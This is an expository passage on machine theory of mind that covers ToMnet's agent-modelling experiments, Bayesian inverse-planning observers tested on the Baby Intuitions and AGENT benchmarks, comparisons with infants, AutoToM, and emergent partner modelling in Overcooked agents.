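Rabinowitz and colleagues also had ToMnet observe agents that were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. These agents earned a reward for reaching a subgoal and another for then consuming their preferred object. One species was blind but had a memory, and its only inputs were its previous action and reward. Another saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around itself but had no memory. The third had the same window and a memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 others.

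The two groups were more alike than one would expect from these numbers. Each came from 30 separately trained networks, ten per species. The researchers made four agents from each network by rearranging its inputs so that it treated a different object as its favourite. For each species, they kept the 20 best-scoring networks out of 33. The held-out agents were new to ToMnet, but they came from the same species as the agents it was trained on, had the same training and had passed the same selection for competence.

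ToMnet inferred which species it was observing from past episodes. It predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that agents without memory would consume whatever objects they met, and that agents with memory would explore and look for the subgoal. The researchers trained versions of ToMnet without particular modules to measure how much those modules contributed. They also ran the full network with embeddings from the wrong agent.

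| ToMnet version, tested on held-out agents | Loss, next action | Loss, objects consumed | Loss, future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, wrong character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| With both, wrong mental state embedding | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

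The loss for the next action is the negative logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to what the agent did, so lower losses are better. The version with only a prediction net had no information about the individual agent except its present situation. Its loss of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 33%, compared with 20% for an even guess among the five actions. The full network reached 48%, but it fell to 18%, slightly worse than an even guess, when given another agent's character embedding. Measured by loss, general expectations about the population account for a little more than half of ToMnet's advantage over guessing.

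The character embedding in this experiment had eight numbers, and the researchers could see no pattern in them. Training went badly when the embedding was limited to two numbers, as before. The researchers then added an *information bottleneck*, which replaces each embedding with a probability distribution and penalises the network for making that distribution differ from a fixed standard one. Information about an agent is worth storing only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. With the bottleneck, ToMnet used two dimensions for the agent's species and two for its preferred object, and left the other four at the standard distribution. For blind agents, it left the preferred-object dimensions at the standard distribution too, because a blind agent's behaviour does not reveal what it prefers.

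The embeddings also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored the maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise, each keeping to the wall on one side. This is good evidence that ToMnet had learned something about agents that its designers had not built in, although the readable format came from the bottleneck.

### A false-belief test in a maze

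To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes moved objects in the maze. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects instantly swapped places with probability 0.1. An agent with a 5 by 5 field of view could see only two squares in each direction, so it often missed the swap and headed back to where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including the new positions.

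In the staged version of the test, an agent sees its favourite blue object, walks away to the subgoal and then has to decide where to go. A swap that moves the object within the agent's field of view serves as the true-belief control. The real agents became much less likely to turn back when they could see that the object had moved, and did not change course when they could not. ToMnet predicted this pattern. Its predictions were less sharp for swaps in ordinary mazes. It correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect an agent more than distant ones, but overestimated the effect of swaps the agent could not see. When trained on agents with different fields of view, ToMnet learned to infer from an agent's past behaviour roughly how far that agent could see.

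The researchers also trained an observer only on mazes without swaps. When they tested it on mazes with swaps, its predictions were qualitatively the same. It had never seen an agent act on a false belief, so it could not have memorised what such agents do. However, the agents it observed had themselves trained in mazes with swaps and had learned to correct course when an object was missing. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not report the result for agents trained only in mazes without swaps, so it is unclear whether the agents' own exposure to swaps mattered.

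A simpler rule than an understanding of belief could also explain the result. In any partially visible maze, an agent's next step depends on what is near it and what it came across earlier, so an observer that has learned this will predict that a distant swap makes no immediate difference. The test cannot distinguish seeing a swap from being close to one, because an agent sees everything inside its square window and nothing outside it. A wall that blocked the agent's view of a nearby object would make the distinction possible. Still, the simpler rule is quite close to the one in the Sally-Anne story, that characters search where they last saw an object, and ToMnet learned it without being given it.

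Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin were more sceptical. They built ToMnet-N, an open-source version of ToMnet that leaves out the mental state net, predicts one action at a time and uses more varied mazes (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). ToMnet-N predicted trajectories accurately in a false-belief test, but they attributed this mainly to pattern recognition, helped by training data in which about 10% of the scenarios involved false beliefs. They may be right about ToMnet-N, although their short paper reports no run without those scenarios. Their explanation does not account for the original result, since ToMnet made similar predictions after training with no swaps.

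### Predicting beliefs as well as actions

To teach ToMnet to report beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues first had to train the agents to estimate where each object was. For every object, an agent assigned a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the object being absent. The researchers then trained ToMnet to predict these estimates from the agents' visible behaviour. ToMnet learned that a swap changes an agent's estimates only if the agent sees it, and that agents with larger fields of view notice more distant changes. As when it predicted actions, it located the limit of an agent's vision too imprecisely.

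Here the designers supplied a record of what each agent believes, which ordinary observations of behaviour lack. Each agent's estimates and actions also came from the same memory, but the agent did not use its estimates to choose its moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged that the method would probably not scale, because real observers rarely have access to other agents' beliefs and nobody can list beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggested that people might instead learn from their own mental states, an idea close to simulation theory.

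*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trained a network only on first-order beliefs, such as where Sally thinks the marble is, and then tested it on second-order beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, and on third-order beliefs. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on first-order questions. Its average accuracy, depending on the setting, was between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three containers. Something the network learned clearly carried over to the harder questions, but it may not have been the ability to track beliefs about beliefs. Anne is often right about what Sally thinks, so a network that ignored Anne and reported Sally's belief would also beat chance.

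### How much was learned from scratch

Rabinowitz and colleagues were contrasting ToMnet with systems in which designers write down how agents plan, and in that sense their claim is fair. They used the same basic architecture for random agents, optimal planners and trained networks, changing only its capacity and which modules were present. ToMnet has no built-in equation for how agents pursue goals, but such an equation generated the behaviour of the planners in its training set. ToMnet therefore learned the assumption of rationality from the population it was trained on.

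The designers also grouped past episodes by agent, so the input already separated one individual from another, and they chose which features of behaviour to predict. They gave ToMnet a complete view of the maze, so it never had to make predictions with part of the maze hidden. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to this last choice. It argues that full access, combined with a fixed training objective, in effect cues the observer to what is relevant, and that the observer has to answer only one type of question. ToMnet does make several kinds of prediction, but the objection holds in a broader sense, because the network never has to work out unprompted that another agent's beliefs are relevant.

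In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested part of the assumption that the observer has a full view. They compared ToMnet with their variant, Trait-ToM, on agents that had to collect a key and reach a door of their preferred colour. Some of the mazes contained obstacles that the agents could see but the observer could not. In predicting the agents' next action, ToMnet's accuracy fell from 60% to 54%, and in predicting their current intention (to find an object, go to it or pick it up), it fell only from 76% to 75%. The hidden obstacles therefore had a limited effect, but the observer could still see the agent, the keys and the doors.

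### When the population changes

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the order in which the observer saw the agents, which impaired the observer far more. The 32 types of agent differed in preferred colour, field of view and search strategy. Half of the types moved at random until they found their target, and the other half guessed where it was and went to check. In one condition, the observer trained on all types mixed together, as ToMnet originally did. In the other two, it trained for 30,000 steps on agents with one combination of strategy and field of view, then moved on to the next combination and never saw the earlier agents again.

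| Training order | Observer | Intentions predicted, random wanderers | Intentions predicted, guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | ToMnet | 88% | 76% |
| Mixed | Trait-ToM | 91% | 82% |
| In sequence, guessers first | ToMnet | 53% | 53% |
| In sequence, guessers first | Trait-ToM | 56% | 56% |
| In sequence, wanderers first | ToMnet | 37% | 47% |
| In sequence, wanderers first | Trait-ToM | 47% | 55% |

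Guessing evenly among the three intentions would be right 33% of the time, so in the worst case ToMnet's predictions about the wanderers were almost useless. Forgetting earlier agents cannot be the whole explanation, because ToMnet predicted the guessers less well when they came last than when they came first. Whatever the mechanism, an observer seems to need the types of agent mixed together during training, since exposure to every type is not enough.

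The table also shows that changing the training regime affected accuracy more than changing the architecture. Trait-ToM uses the agent's past behaviour to set the weights of the prediction net, whereas ToMnet adds a character embedding to the net's inputs. Trait-ToM's design improved accuracy by 2 to 11 points, while switching from mixed to sequential training reduced it by 22 to 52 points. Both observers learned about intentions from labels that the agents provided during training, so the three categories came from the designers.

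Nguyen and colleagues repeated the false-belief test with doors that swapped places. For each swap, they measured how much it changed an agent's later movements and how much the observer predicted it would. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 for ToMnet, depending on the agent's field of view, and slightly higher for Trait-ToM. This reproduces the original finding in a different environment, though here the training mazes could contain swaps. Assistants that used either observer's predictions helped agents with a narrow field of view reach their goals more often than those agents did alone.

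Other successors changed what the observer has to infer. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers an agent's social network from its past movements and uses it to predict where the agent wants to go, with over 80% accuracy. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams. Teammates react to the observer, so their behaviour depends partly on what the observer is like. The network therefore receives a profile of the observer as an extra input. The original ToMnet did not need this input because its agents acted alone and the observer could not affect them.

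The choice of training population matters in practice when an observer has to work with the agents it models. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style model to adapt to unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It defines the possible intentions in advance and creates varied partners by adding random bonuses to each agent's reward during training, so that the agents develop different habits. Another common method is to save copies of agents early, midway and late in their training, which gives partners of different skill. Saeed Hedayatian and colleagues reported a case in which a more diverse training population led to worse coordination with new partners (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Coordination depended more on whether the population made it useful to learn what a partner was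 like.

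## Observers with built-in assumptions, tested against infants

ToMnet learned to expect rational behaviour because the agents in its training population planned well. Designers can instead write that expectation into the observer, which can then interpret an agent's route without having trained on other agents. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, trace this method to a 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who described the way people understand actions as inverse planning. The observer runs a planner for each goal the agent might have, compares the results with what the agent did, and applies Bayes' rule:

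P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | g, s) · P(g).

Here g is a goal, a is the observed actions and s is the situation. The observer starts with a prior over goals, P(g), and uses the planner to compute the likelihood P(a | g, s), usually with the Boltzmann-rational formula. Combining the two gives the posterior P(g | a, s).

Suppose an agent walks east along a corridor. A red ball lies in an alcove one step north of the corridor, and a blue ball lies at the east end. Each step has a cost of 1. Until the agent reaches the alcove, east is the best direction for either ball, so its steps give no evidence about which ball it wants. The next step east, past the alcove, is on the shortest route to the blue ball but adds two steps to the route to the red ball, one out and one back. The formula therefore makes that step exp(2β) times as likely if the agent wants the blue ball, and each further step east multiplies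 the odds in favor of blue by the same factor.

With β = 0.8 and even odds at the start, the probability that the agent wants blue rises to 83% after one step past the alcove and 96% after two. With β = 0.2, the observer treats the agent as careless, and the same steps raise the probability only to 60% and 69%. The prior also matters. If the agent's history had suggested only a 20% chance that it wanted blue, two steps at β = 0.8 would raise that to 86%.

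Baker and colleagues later added beliefs and called the result Bayesian theory of mind. The planner now finds the best route through the world as the agent believes it to be. The designers also have to specify what the agent can see and how what it sees changes its beliefs, which the Sally-Anne story leaves out.

### A benchmark based on infant experiments

Infants already seem to have expectations about agents in their first year. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. When the toys changed places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than if it reached right for the ball. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

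Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned experiments of this kind into a test that both infants and machines can take. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation videos, in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by a test video. The episodes cover five expectations:

- An agent that has repeatedly gone to one object will go to it again, even after the objects have changed places.
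- A preference belongs to the agent that showed it, and a newcomer may not share it.
- An agent may go to its less preferred object if walls surround the preferred one.
- An agent that has used a key to remove a barrier will not fetch the key when no barrier is in the way.
- An agent will take an efficient route to its goal, unless it has previously wandered.

Gandhi and colleagues scored observers by *violation of expectation*. After the same familiarisation videos, the observer sees two versions of a test video. It passes if its measure of surprise is higher for the version that the designers consider less plausible, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time. The implausible version usually looks more like the familiarisation videos, so an observer that only matches appearances should fail. In the implausible version of the preference task, for example, the agent follows its old path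 to the old location, but the other object is now there.

The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes in four tasks, and every episode ends plausibly. In 10,000 of them, an agent walks to the only object in the grid. In another 10,000, an agent consistently chooses between two objects right beside it. A further 4,000 introduce new agents partway through, and the last 4,000 show an agent using a key to let itself out of an enclosure. An observer that learns only from these episodes has to combine what it has learned about walking and about preferences, because no training task requires an agent to walk to the object it prefers.

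Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks based on ToMnet's design. One predicted the next frame of the video. The other two predicted the agent's next move, and differed in whether they processed the familiarisation frames in order or separately. Each network's surprise was measured as its largest prediction error at any step of the test video. All three learned the training tasks, but in the preference task the two networks that processed frames in order scored 48%, no better than guessing. In about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The network that processed frames separately scored 26%, well below chance, because it had learned to associate the agent with a location.

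The networks were much better at predicting efficient routes, with scores from 93% to nearly 100%. But the two that processed frames in order barely distinguished agents that had taken direct routes from agents that had wandered. Gandhi and colleagues describe no wandering agents in the training tasks, so the networks had little opportunity to learn that agents differ in this way. In the key task, the networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but between 47% and 63% when they had to recognise whether the barrier was in the way. The rule "agents go straight to the object" accounts for both scores.

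### What infants expected

The benchmark's answers came from earlier infant studies, which had used displays such as puppets, human hands and cartoons. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the benchmark's own videos to 58 infants aged about 11 months. Each task had 47 to 49 infants, who watched at home over a video call. An experimenter who did not know which video was playing timed how long they looked.

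The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected video in only two of the six tasks. They did so when the agent went to a new object (p = 0.049) and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long route (p = 0.008). The p-value for the new-object task was barely below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the same effect had appeared in an earlier experiment with 24 infants (p = 0.040).

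In the remaining four tasks, Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference in the predicted direction. Infants may still have the relevant expectations, because earlier studies using other displays had found them. The infants had no experience of what the key could do. When the walls changed between familiarisation and test, they may have thought the agent was in a new place where its old preference need not apply. A newcomer appeared in only one of the two test videos for its task, and its novelty may have held their attention.

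Stojnić and colleagues also concluded that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new environment, but the evidence is weak. The infants did not look reliably longer when such an agent continued to wander (p = 0.119). The conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between their reactions to inefficient and efficient agents (p = 0.484), and a study with this sample size could easily miss one.

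The researchers ran the three kinds of network on the same videos and put infant looking times and network prediction errors on a common scale. The typical difference from the infants was 0.297 for the video network and 0.319 and 0.492 for the other two. A hypothetical observer that is never surprised came closer, at 0.143. This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because infants showed no clear surprise in four of the six tasks and the hypothetical observer matches that by default. The result for preferences is more informative, with infants connecting the agent's goal with an object and none of the networks doing so.

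### A Bayesian observer for the same benchmark

Before the infant results appeared, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) hand-built an observer for the benchmark in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They assumed that agents pursue objects, that each agent has its own preferences and level of efficiency, and that agents choose moves by the Boltzmann-rational formula. They described the grid in a planning language, including the cost of each move and the effect of a key on a lock. Another rule removed unreachable objects from an agent's possible goals and divided their probability among the rest.

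During an episode, the system learns each agent's preferences and its β. It is *hierarchical* because it has a prior over these traits as well as over the goal in each trial, so evidence accumulates from one trial to the next. The prior treats all objects alike, so with two objects, the probability that the agent will choose the blue one starts at 1/2. After eight blue choices, it is (1 + 8)/(2 + 8), or 90%. If the agent then goes to the red object, the probability that red is its goal rises from 10% to nearly 100%, a change of about 0.9. A new agent has no history, so if it chooses red, the change is only about 0.5.

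Learning β works in a similar way. The system has five candidate values between 0.2 and 0.8. In a corridor where one direction leads to the goal and the other leads away, an agent with β = 0.8 steps towards the goal 83% of the time and one with β = 0.2 does so 60% of the time. Ten steps towards the goal multiply the odds of β = 0.8 over β = 0.2 by about 27. All five values are positive, so the system cannot represent an agent that seeks out what it dislikes. This restriction is at least part of how the system avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

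To judge whether a test video is plausible, the system measures how far its beliefs about the agent's goal and efficiency shifted, and how improbable the observations were. It converts each measure to a rating between 0 and 1 and multiplies the ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted the goal and efficiency conversions to 220 synthetic episodes they generated, because the benchmark's training set has no implausible endings. They set the conversion for improbability by hand. With the fitted values, the goal rating crosses one half when the system's beliefs about the goal shift by about 0.5.

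| Task in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark | Three learned networks | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system | Infants showed the predicted surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers an object, not a place | 26–48% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 48–50% | 99.2% | No |
| Preferred object is inaccessible | 74–82% | 99.7% | No |
| Efficient agent avoids its old, now longer path | 93–99% | 94.9% | Yes |
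| Inefficient agent may remain inefficient | 50–74% | 96.6% | No |
| Agent fetches the key only when needed | 67–80% | 98.5% | No |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks received video frames while the Bayesian system read the identity and position of every agent and object from data files. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant of the Bayesian system that first extracted this information from three-dimensional scenes performed about as well on another version of the benchmark. Still, the networks had to learn to interpret images as well as to predict, and some of their errors may have come from misreading the images.

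The system also differs from the infants in that it performed almost perfectly in four tasks where they showed no reliable sign of the predicted expectation. It is closer to an idealised version of what psychologists think people know about agents than to a model of an 11-month-old. Infants probably notice things that the system ignores, such as a change of place or the novelty of a new shape, and they know less about keys.

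### A planner and a network with the same inputs

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, compared a planner-based observer with a network, giving both the same information about each scene. Their benchmark has 8,400 animations, in which a sphere, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps, gaps and bridges. The animations cover four scenarios, each testing a different expectation. An observer should expect agents to pursue the objects they prefer and to take efficient routes. If an agent jumps behind a screen, the observer should expect an obstacle there. If an agent will climb a higher wall for one object than for another, the observer should expect it to choose that object when both are available.

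Their planner-based observer, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for everything else. It guesses the strength of gravity, the friction, the reward the agent attaches to each object and the cost of effort. The planner then finds a path that maximises

reward for the object reached − total cost of the forces needed to get there.

BIPaCK favours guesses whose planned paths lie close to observed paths. It first fits these guesses to the training set, then adjusts them for each agent after the familiarisation videos. It measures surprise as the average distance between the predicted path and the agent's actual path. The designers built in the planner, the simulator and the assumption that goals are objects. Training only estimates quantities such as gravity and the penalty for effort.

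The network, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents each scene as a set of connected entities. Like BIPaCK, it received the exact position, size, colour and type of every entity. It had to learn from about 1,900 training trials how agents and obstacles affect one another. Shu and colleagues tested both observers on trials like those in the training set, on a type of trial withheld from training, and on a whole withheld scenario.

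| Training on AGENT | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial withheld | 65% | 94% |
| One scenario withheld | 71% | 94% |

Individual adults ranked the surprising video above the expected one 91% of the time. After training on everything, ToMnet-G was nearly as accurate, but it had not learned the same thing as people. In two of the four types of preference trial, the test video placed a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object. Agents always avoided that obstacle, so an observer could ignore their preferences and still be right. ToMnet-G scored 100% on these two types, but only 57% and 67% on the two without the harder obstacle as a clue.

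Leaving a type of trial out of training exposed other gaps. One type compared a path that went through a wall with one that did not. ToMnet-G scored 5% on this type when it had not trained on it, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising. BIPaCK scored 100% on the same trials because its simulator does not let solid things pass through each other. This part of its advantage came from built-in physics and had little to do with psychology.

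BIPaCK's worst results came from errors in its estimate of how much effort jumping took. When walls were low, it sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around them when the agent in fact jumped over. Familiarisation videos helped to correct the estimate, and without them BIPaCK's accuracy in such cases would have been another 10 to 15% lower.

### The objection that the builders knew the test

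These systems may have done well because their designers already knew the tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their system after Gandhi and colleagues had released the benchmark, and its parts match the tasks closely. The rule about unreachable objects fits the task about inaccessible goals, and the separate preferences for each agent fit the task about newcomers. The 220 synthetic episodes resembled the test episodes and included implausible endings, which the networks never had in training. The scores show that these assumptions are enough to pass the benchmark, but not that an observer needs all of them or that the system could handle a task its designers had not foreseen.

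BIPaCK lost only two percentage points on withheld scenarios, which partly supports the case for built-in structure. The results show that estimates of effort and gravity from some scenarios also work in others, while ToMnet-G's learned rules often did not. But withholding a scenario from the training set removes little of BIPaCK's knowledge, because most of it was built in. Its designers knew all four scenarios when they decided what to build in, and the same team had written the benchmark.

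A stronger reply is that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had proposed the core of the method, with its goals, costs and planner, twelve years before either benchmark. Another is that BIPaCK could not succeed by rerunning the program that had generated the data. Shu and colleagues produced the agents' paths from hand-written motion rules in a different simulator, so BIPaCK's planner had to approximate them. The same core also worked on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which another team had designed, though extending it took considerable work. Gandhi and colleagues thought the extension would be difficult because the method needs information that their videos do not directly provide, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to write a new description of the world and add the prior over agents' traits.

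The experiments show that these networks did not acquire the right expectations from these videos, but they leave open what a network could learn from a much larger and more varied record of behaviour. Videos of simple moving shapes are a narrow source for learning about minds and solid objects, whereas an infant has had 11 months of watching people, on top of whatever evolution supplied. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not be enough, and both teams allow systems to learn from other data first.

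### Agent models proposed by a language model

Building an agent model by hand for each new setting is slow, and hardly possible when stories can be about anything. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) combines a Bayesian planner with language models, whose pretraining supplies knowledge about the world. It reports 81.3% accuracy on questions about people's beliefs and goals that draw on both video and text, compared with 93.0% for human participants. On one type of belief question, GPT-4 alone reached 94%.

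Zhang and colleagues went further with AutoToM, in which a language model also designs the agent model. Given a story and a question, the language model first extracts what an onlooker could observe, such as the state of the room and what people do and say. It then proposes which mental variables matter, such as a belief and a goal, and suggests a few possible values for each. It discards the unlikely values and estimates the probabilities that connect the rest, such as how likely Sally is to walk to the basket if she wants the marble and thinks it is there. AutoToM combines these estimates by Bayes' rule and returns the most probable answer.

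AutoToM starts with a simple model of the latest moment in the story. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental variable or includes an earlier moment. It compares models by the score

U = −H − α|M|,

where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain), |M| is the number of mental variables and α is the price of each. Suppose a model without Sally's beliefs gives basket and box 50% each, so H is 0.69. If adding her belief raises "basket" to 95%, H falls to 0.20, and the extra variable is worth including as long as α is below 0.49. The score measures confidence and not correctness, however. A model that made AutoToM 95% sure of "box" would score just as well.

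Zhang and colleagues presented a later version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. According to a third-party summary, *AutoToM* averages 82.43% accuracy on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 73.94% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 63.39% for its GPT-4o. Both language models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap may not indicate how much an explicit agent model would add to a current system.

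AutoToM's structure comes from its designers and from a language model. The designers decided that mental states cause actions and that beliefs depend on observations, and they specified how one agent's beliefs can include another's. These are the standard assumptions of Bayesian theory of mind. The language model supplies the particular variables, their possible values and the probabilities. In BIPaCK and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system, a planner calculates how likely an action is for an agent with a given goal. In AutoToM, the language model estimates this likelihood, so the assumption that people act sensibly comes largely from its training text.

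The Bayesian step applies one set of estimates consistently but cannot correct wrong ones, so a system that takes its probabilities from a language model will reproduce that model's mistakes about people. There is some reason to doubt the language model's understanding of agents. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the answers of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o with those of rule-based models built from beliefs, desires and costs, and with versions that lacked one of these parts. It also checked whether GPT-4o's answers agreed across two settings with the same logical structure but different stories. It concluded that GPT-4o lacks core features of theory of mind, though this finding applies to an old model.

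## Networks trained with no instruction to model others

ToMnet, BIPaCK and AutoToM were designed to model agents. Unlike ToMnet, a network trained only to earn reward in a shared task has no modules dedicated to other agents and is not scored on predicting them. Representing what its partner is like might still increase its reward, and any agent model it acquired would then have come from the task and the partners it trained with.

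### Cooking with partners of different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues looked for such a model in Overcooked-AI, a research version of the cooking game Overcooked (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025). Two agents share a kitchen no larger than 5 by 5 squares and earn a reward for every soup they deliver. One subtask is to put ingredients in a pot, and the other is to serve, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup.

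The agent under study is a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. At every step, it updates this memory by combining it with its current view of the kitchen. Early in training, the agent also earned small rewards for putting onions in the pot and for cooking a correct soup, but it never earned a reward for predicting its partner.

The researchers trained the partner networks beforehand and then left them unchanged. Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions, and each partner had a separate wait for each subtask. Training partners had waits of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, and test partners had waits of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Of the 25 possible test partners, 21 had at least one wait that never occurred in training. At every step, the agent could choose which subtask its partner worked on. A partner that waits 10 steps when preparing ingredients and none when serving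 should serve, but the agent has to discover these waits during the episode.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent, which had a memory, trained with varied partners and could direct them, with three others. The first had no memory, and the second trained with only one partner. The third trained with the full range of partners but could not direct them, and its partner changed subtasks once, halfway through. The original agent delivered more soup than the first two. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever subtask they did faster.

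The researchers then examined the memories of the three recurrent agents. They ran each agent for 4,600 episodes, 20 with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchen layouts. The test waits allow only 25 partners, so some of the 46 must have had other speeds. The researchers averaged the memory from the start of the episode up to a given step and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from that average.

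At the first step, probes that predicted new partners' speeds from each agent's memory did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents as the episode went on. It rose most for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, less for the agent that had trained with a single partner, and least for the agent that had trained with varied partners but could not direct them.

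### What the memory contains

Probes could read something about partners' speeds even from the memory of the single-partner agent, which never had any reason to tell partners apart during training. A fast partner changes the kitchen more quickly than a slow one, and a recurrent network retains some trace of its inputs. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned to model its partner, and the evidence has to come from differences in probe results between agents.

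The agent without control had less opportunity to learn both speeds, because its partner changed subtasks only once. This could explain a gap in the first half of the episode, when the agent had seen its partner do only one kind of work, but it does not explain the whole result. When the researchers plotted the agents' memories from the last 50 steps, after the agent without control had seen both kinds of work, its memories still showed the least structure related to partner speed.

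The high accuracy in the agent that gives orders has another possible explanation. If the agent keeps a partner serving for most of an episode, its memory may hold a trace of those orders, and a probe could use that trace to predict that the partner is better at serving. The agent still needs some basis for its orders, but this could be much simpler than an estimate of two speeds. For example, it could keep the partner on its current subtask while soups arrive quickly and switch the partner to another when they don't. This rule requires a memory, adapts to new partners and gives each partner roughly the right work.

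A causal intervention could help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent relies on an estimate of its partner's serving speed, altering that estimate in its memory should change the orders it gives. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest a related experiment in which an agent starts an episode with its memory from the end of an earlier one with the same partner. If the memory holds a usable partner model, the agent should need less time to adapt.

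The researchers also tested the probes only on partners used in training. For each of the 46 partners, they trained the probes on 16 episodes and tested them on the other four. A probe could therefore pass the test by recognising individual partners, without reading speed in a way that extends to new ones.

### When knowing the partner is useful

A detail in the paper's appendix supports the claim in its title that partner modelling emerges only when it matters. The agent always waited two steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it learned a strategy that did not depend on its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn the task. A modest change in the agent's speed, with the architecture and partners unchanged, was enough to remove the signs of a partner model.

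The results show that a model of the partner can arise at the right speed, but not how reliably it does. For each kitchen, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the agent five times and kept the run that earned the most reward. If partner modelling increases reward, this procedure favours runs in which it appears.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the partner at an unpredictable time in half of the training episodes. Halfway through every test episode, they replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving with one that had the opposite speeds. The agent's rate of soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested, and on average the agent moved the new partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. Its memory also shifted towards the states typical of episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. The agent had been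 trained to deal with replacements, but its recovery shows that it had not simply fixed the division of labour early in the episode. A simple rule of switching the partner's task when soups arrive slowly would produce the same recovery.

In a third experiment, the agent could not see the kitchen and perceived only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partner always prepared ingredients, but acted at random some of the time. In tests with six new partners, the blind agent that had trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A blind agent trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and one without a memory delivered 1.08. The agent probably judged its partner by indirect signs, such as whether soup was ready when the agent reached the pot.

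Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling, but here they report only the agents' scores, without probing the agents' memories. Each test partner acted at random either at most 10% of the time or at least 90% of the time, so an agent could do well by sorting partners into useful and useless.

The blind agent could not give orders, so control over a partner cannot be the only condition that favours a partner model. The agent could do more of the preparation itself when its partner was useless, and that may have been enough to favour one. The common factor seems to be that learning about the partner changes what the agent should do next, which agrees with Hedayatian and colleagues' findings on varied training partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues looked only for simple traits in a single game, and they leave open whether the same kind of network could learn how its partner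 sees it.

### Partners modelled on oneself

Many reinforcement learning agents train by *self-play* rather than with a varied population. In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy of itself. The partner always does what the agent would have done in its place, so the agent has nothing to learn about it. The pair can also settle on arbitrary conventions. If both copies always keep to the left in a narrow passage, they never collide with each other, but either one will collide with a person who keeps to the right.

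*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2019) tested agents trained by self-play in the game Overcooked. These agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a network that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents trained to work with that network. The results with real people were similar, but the difference was smaller. A self-play agent may have no explicit model of its partner, but it behaves as if its partner were a copy of itself.

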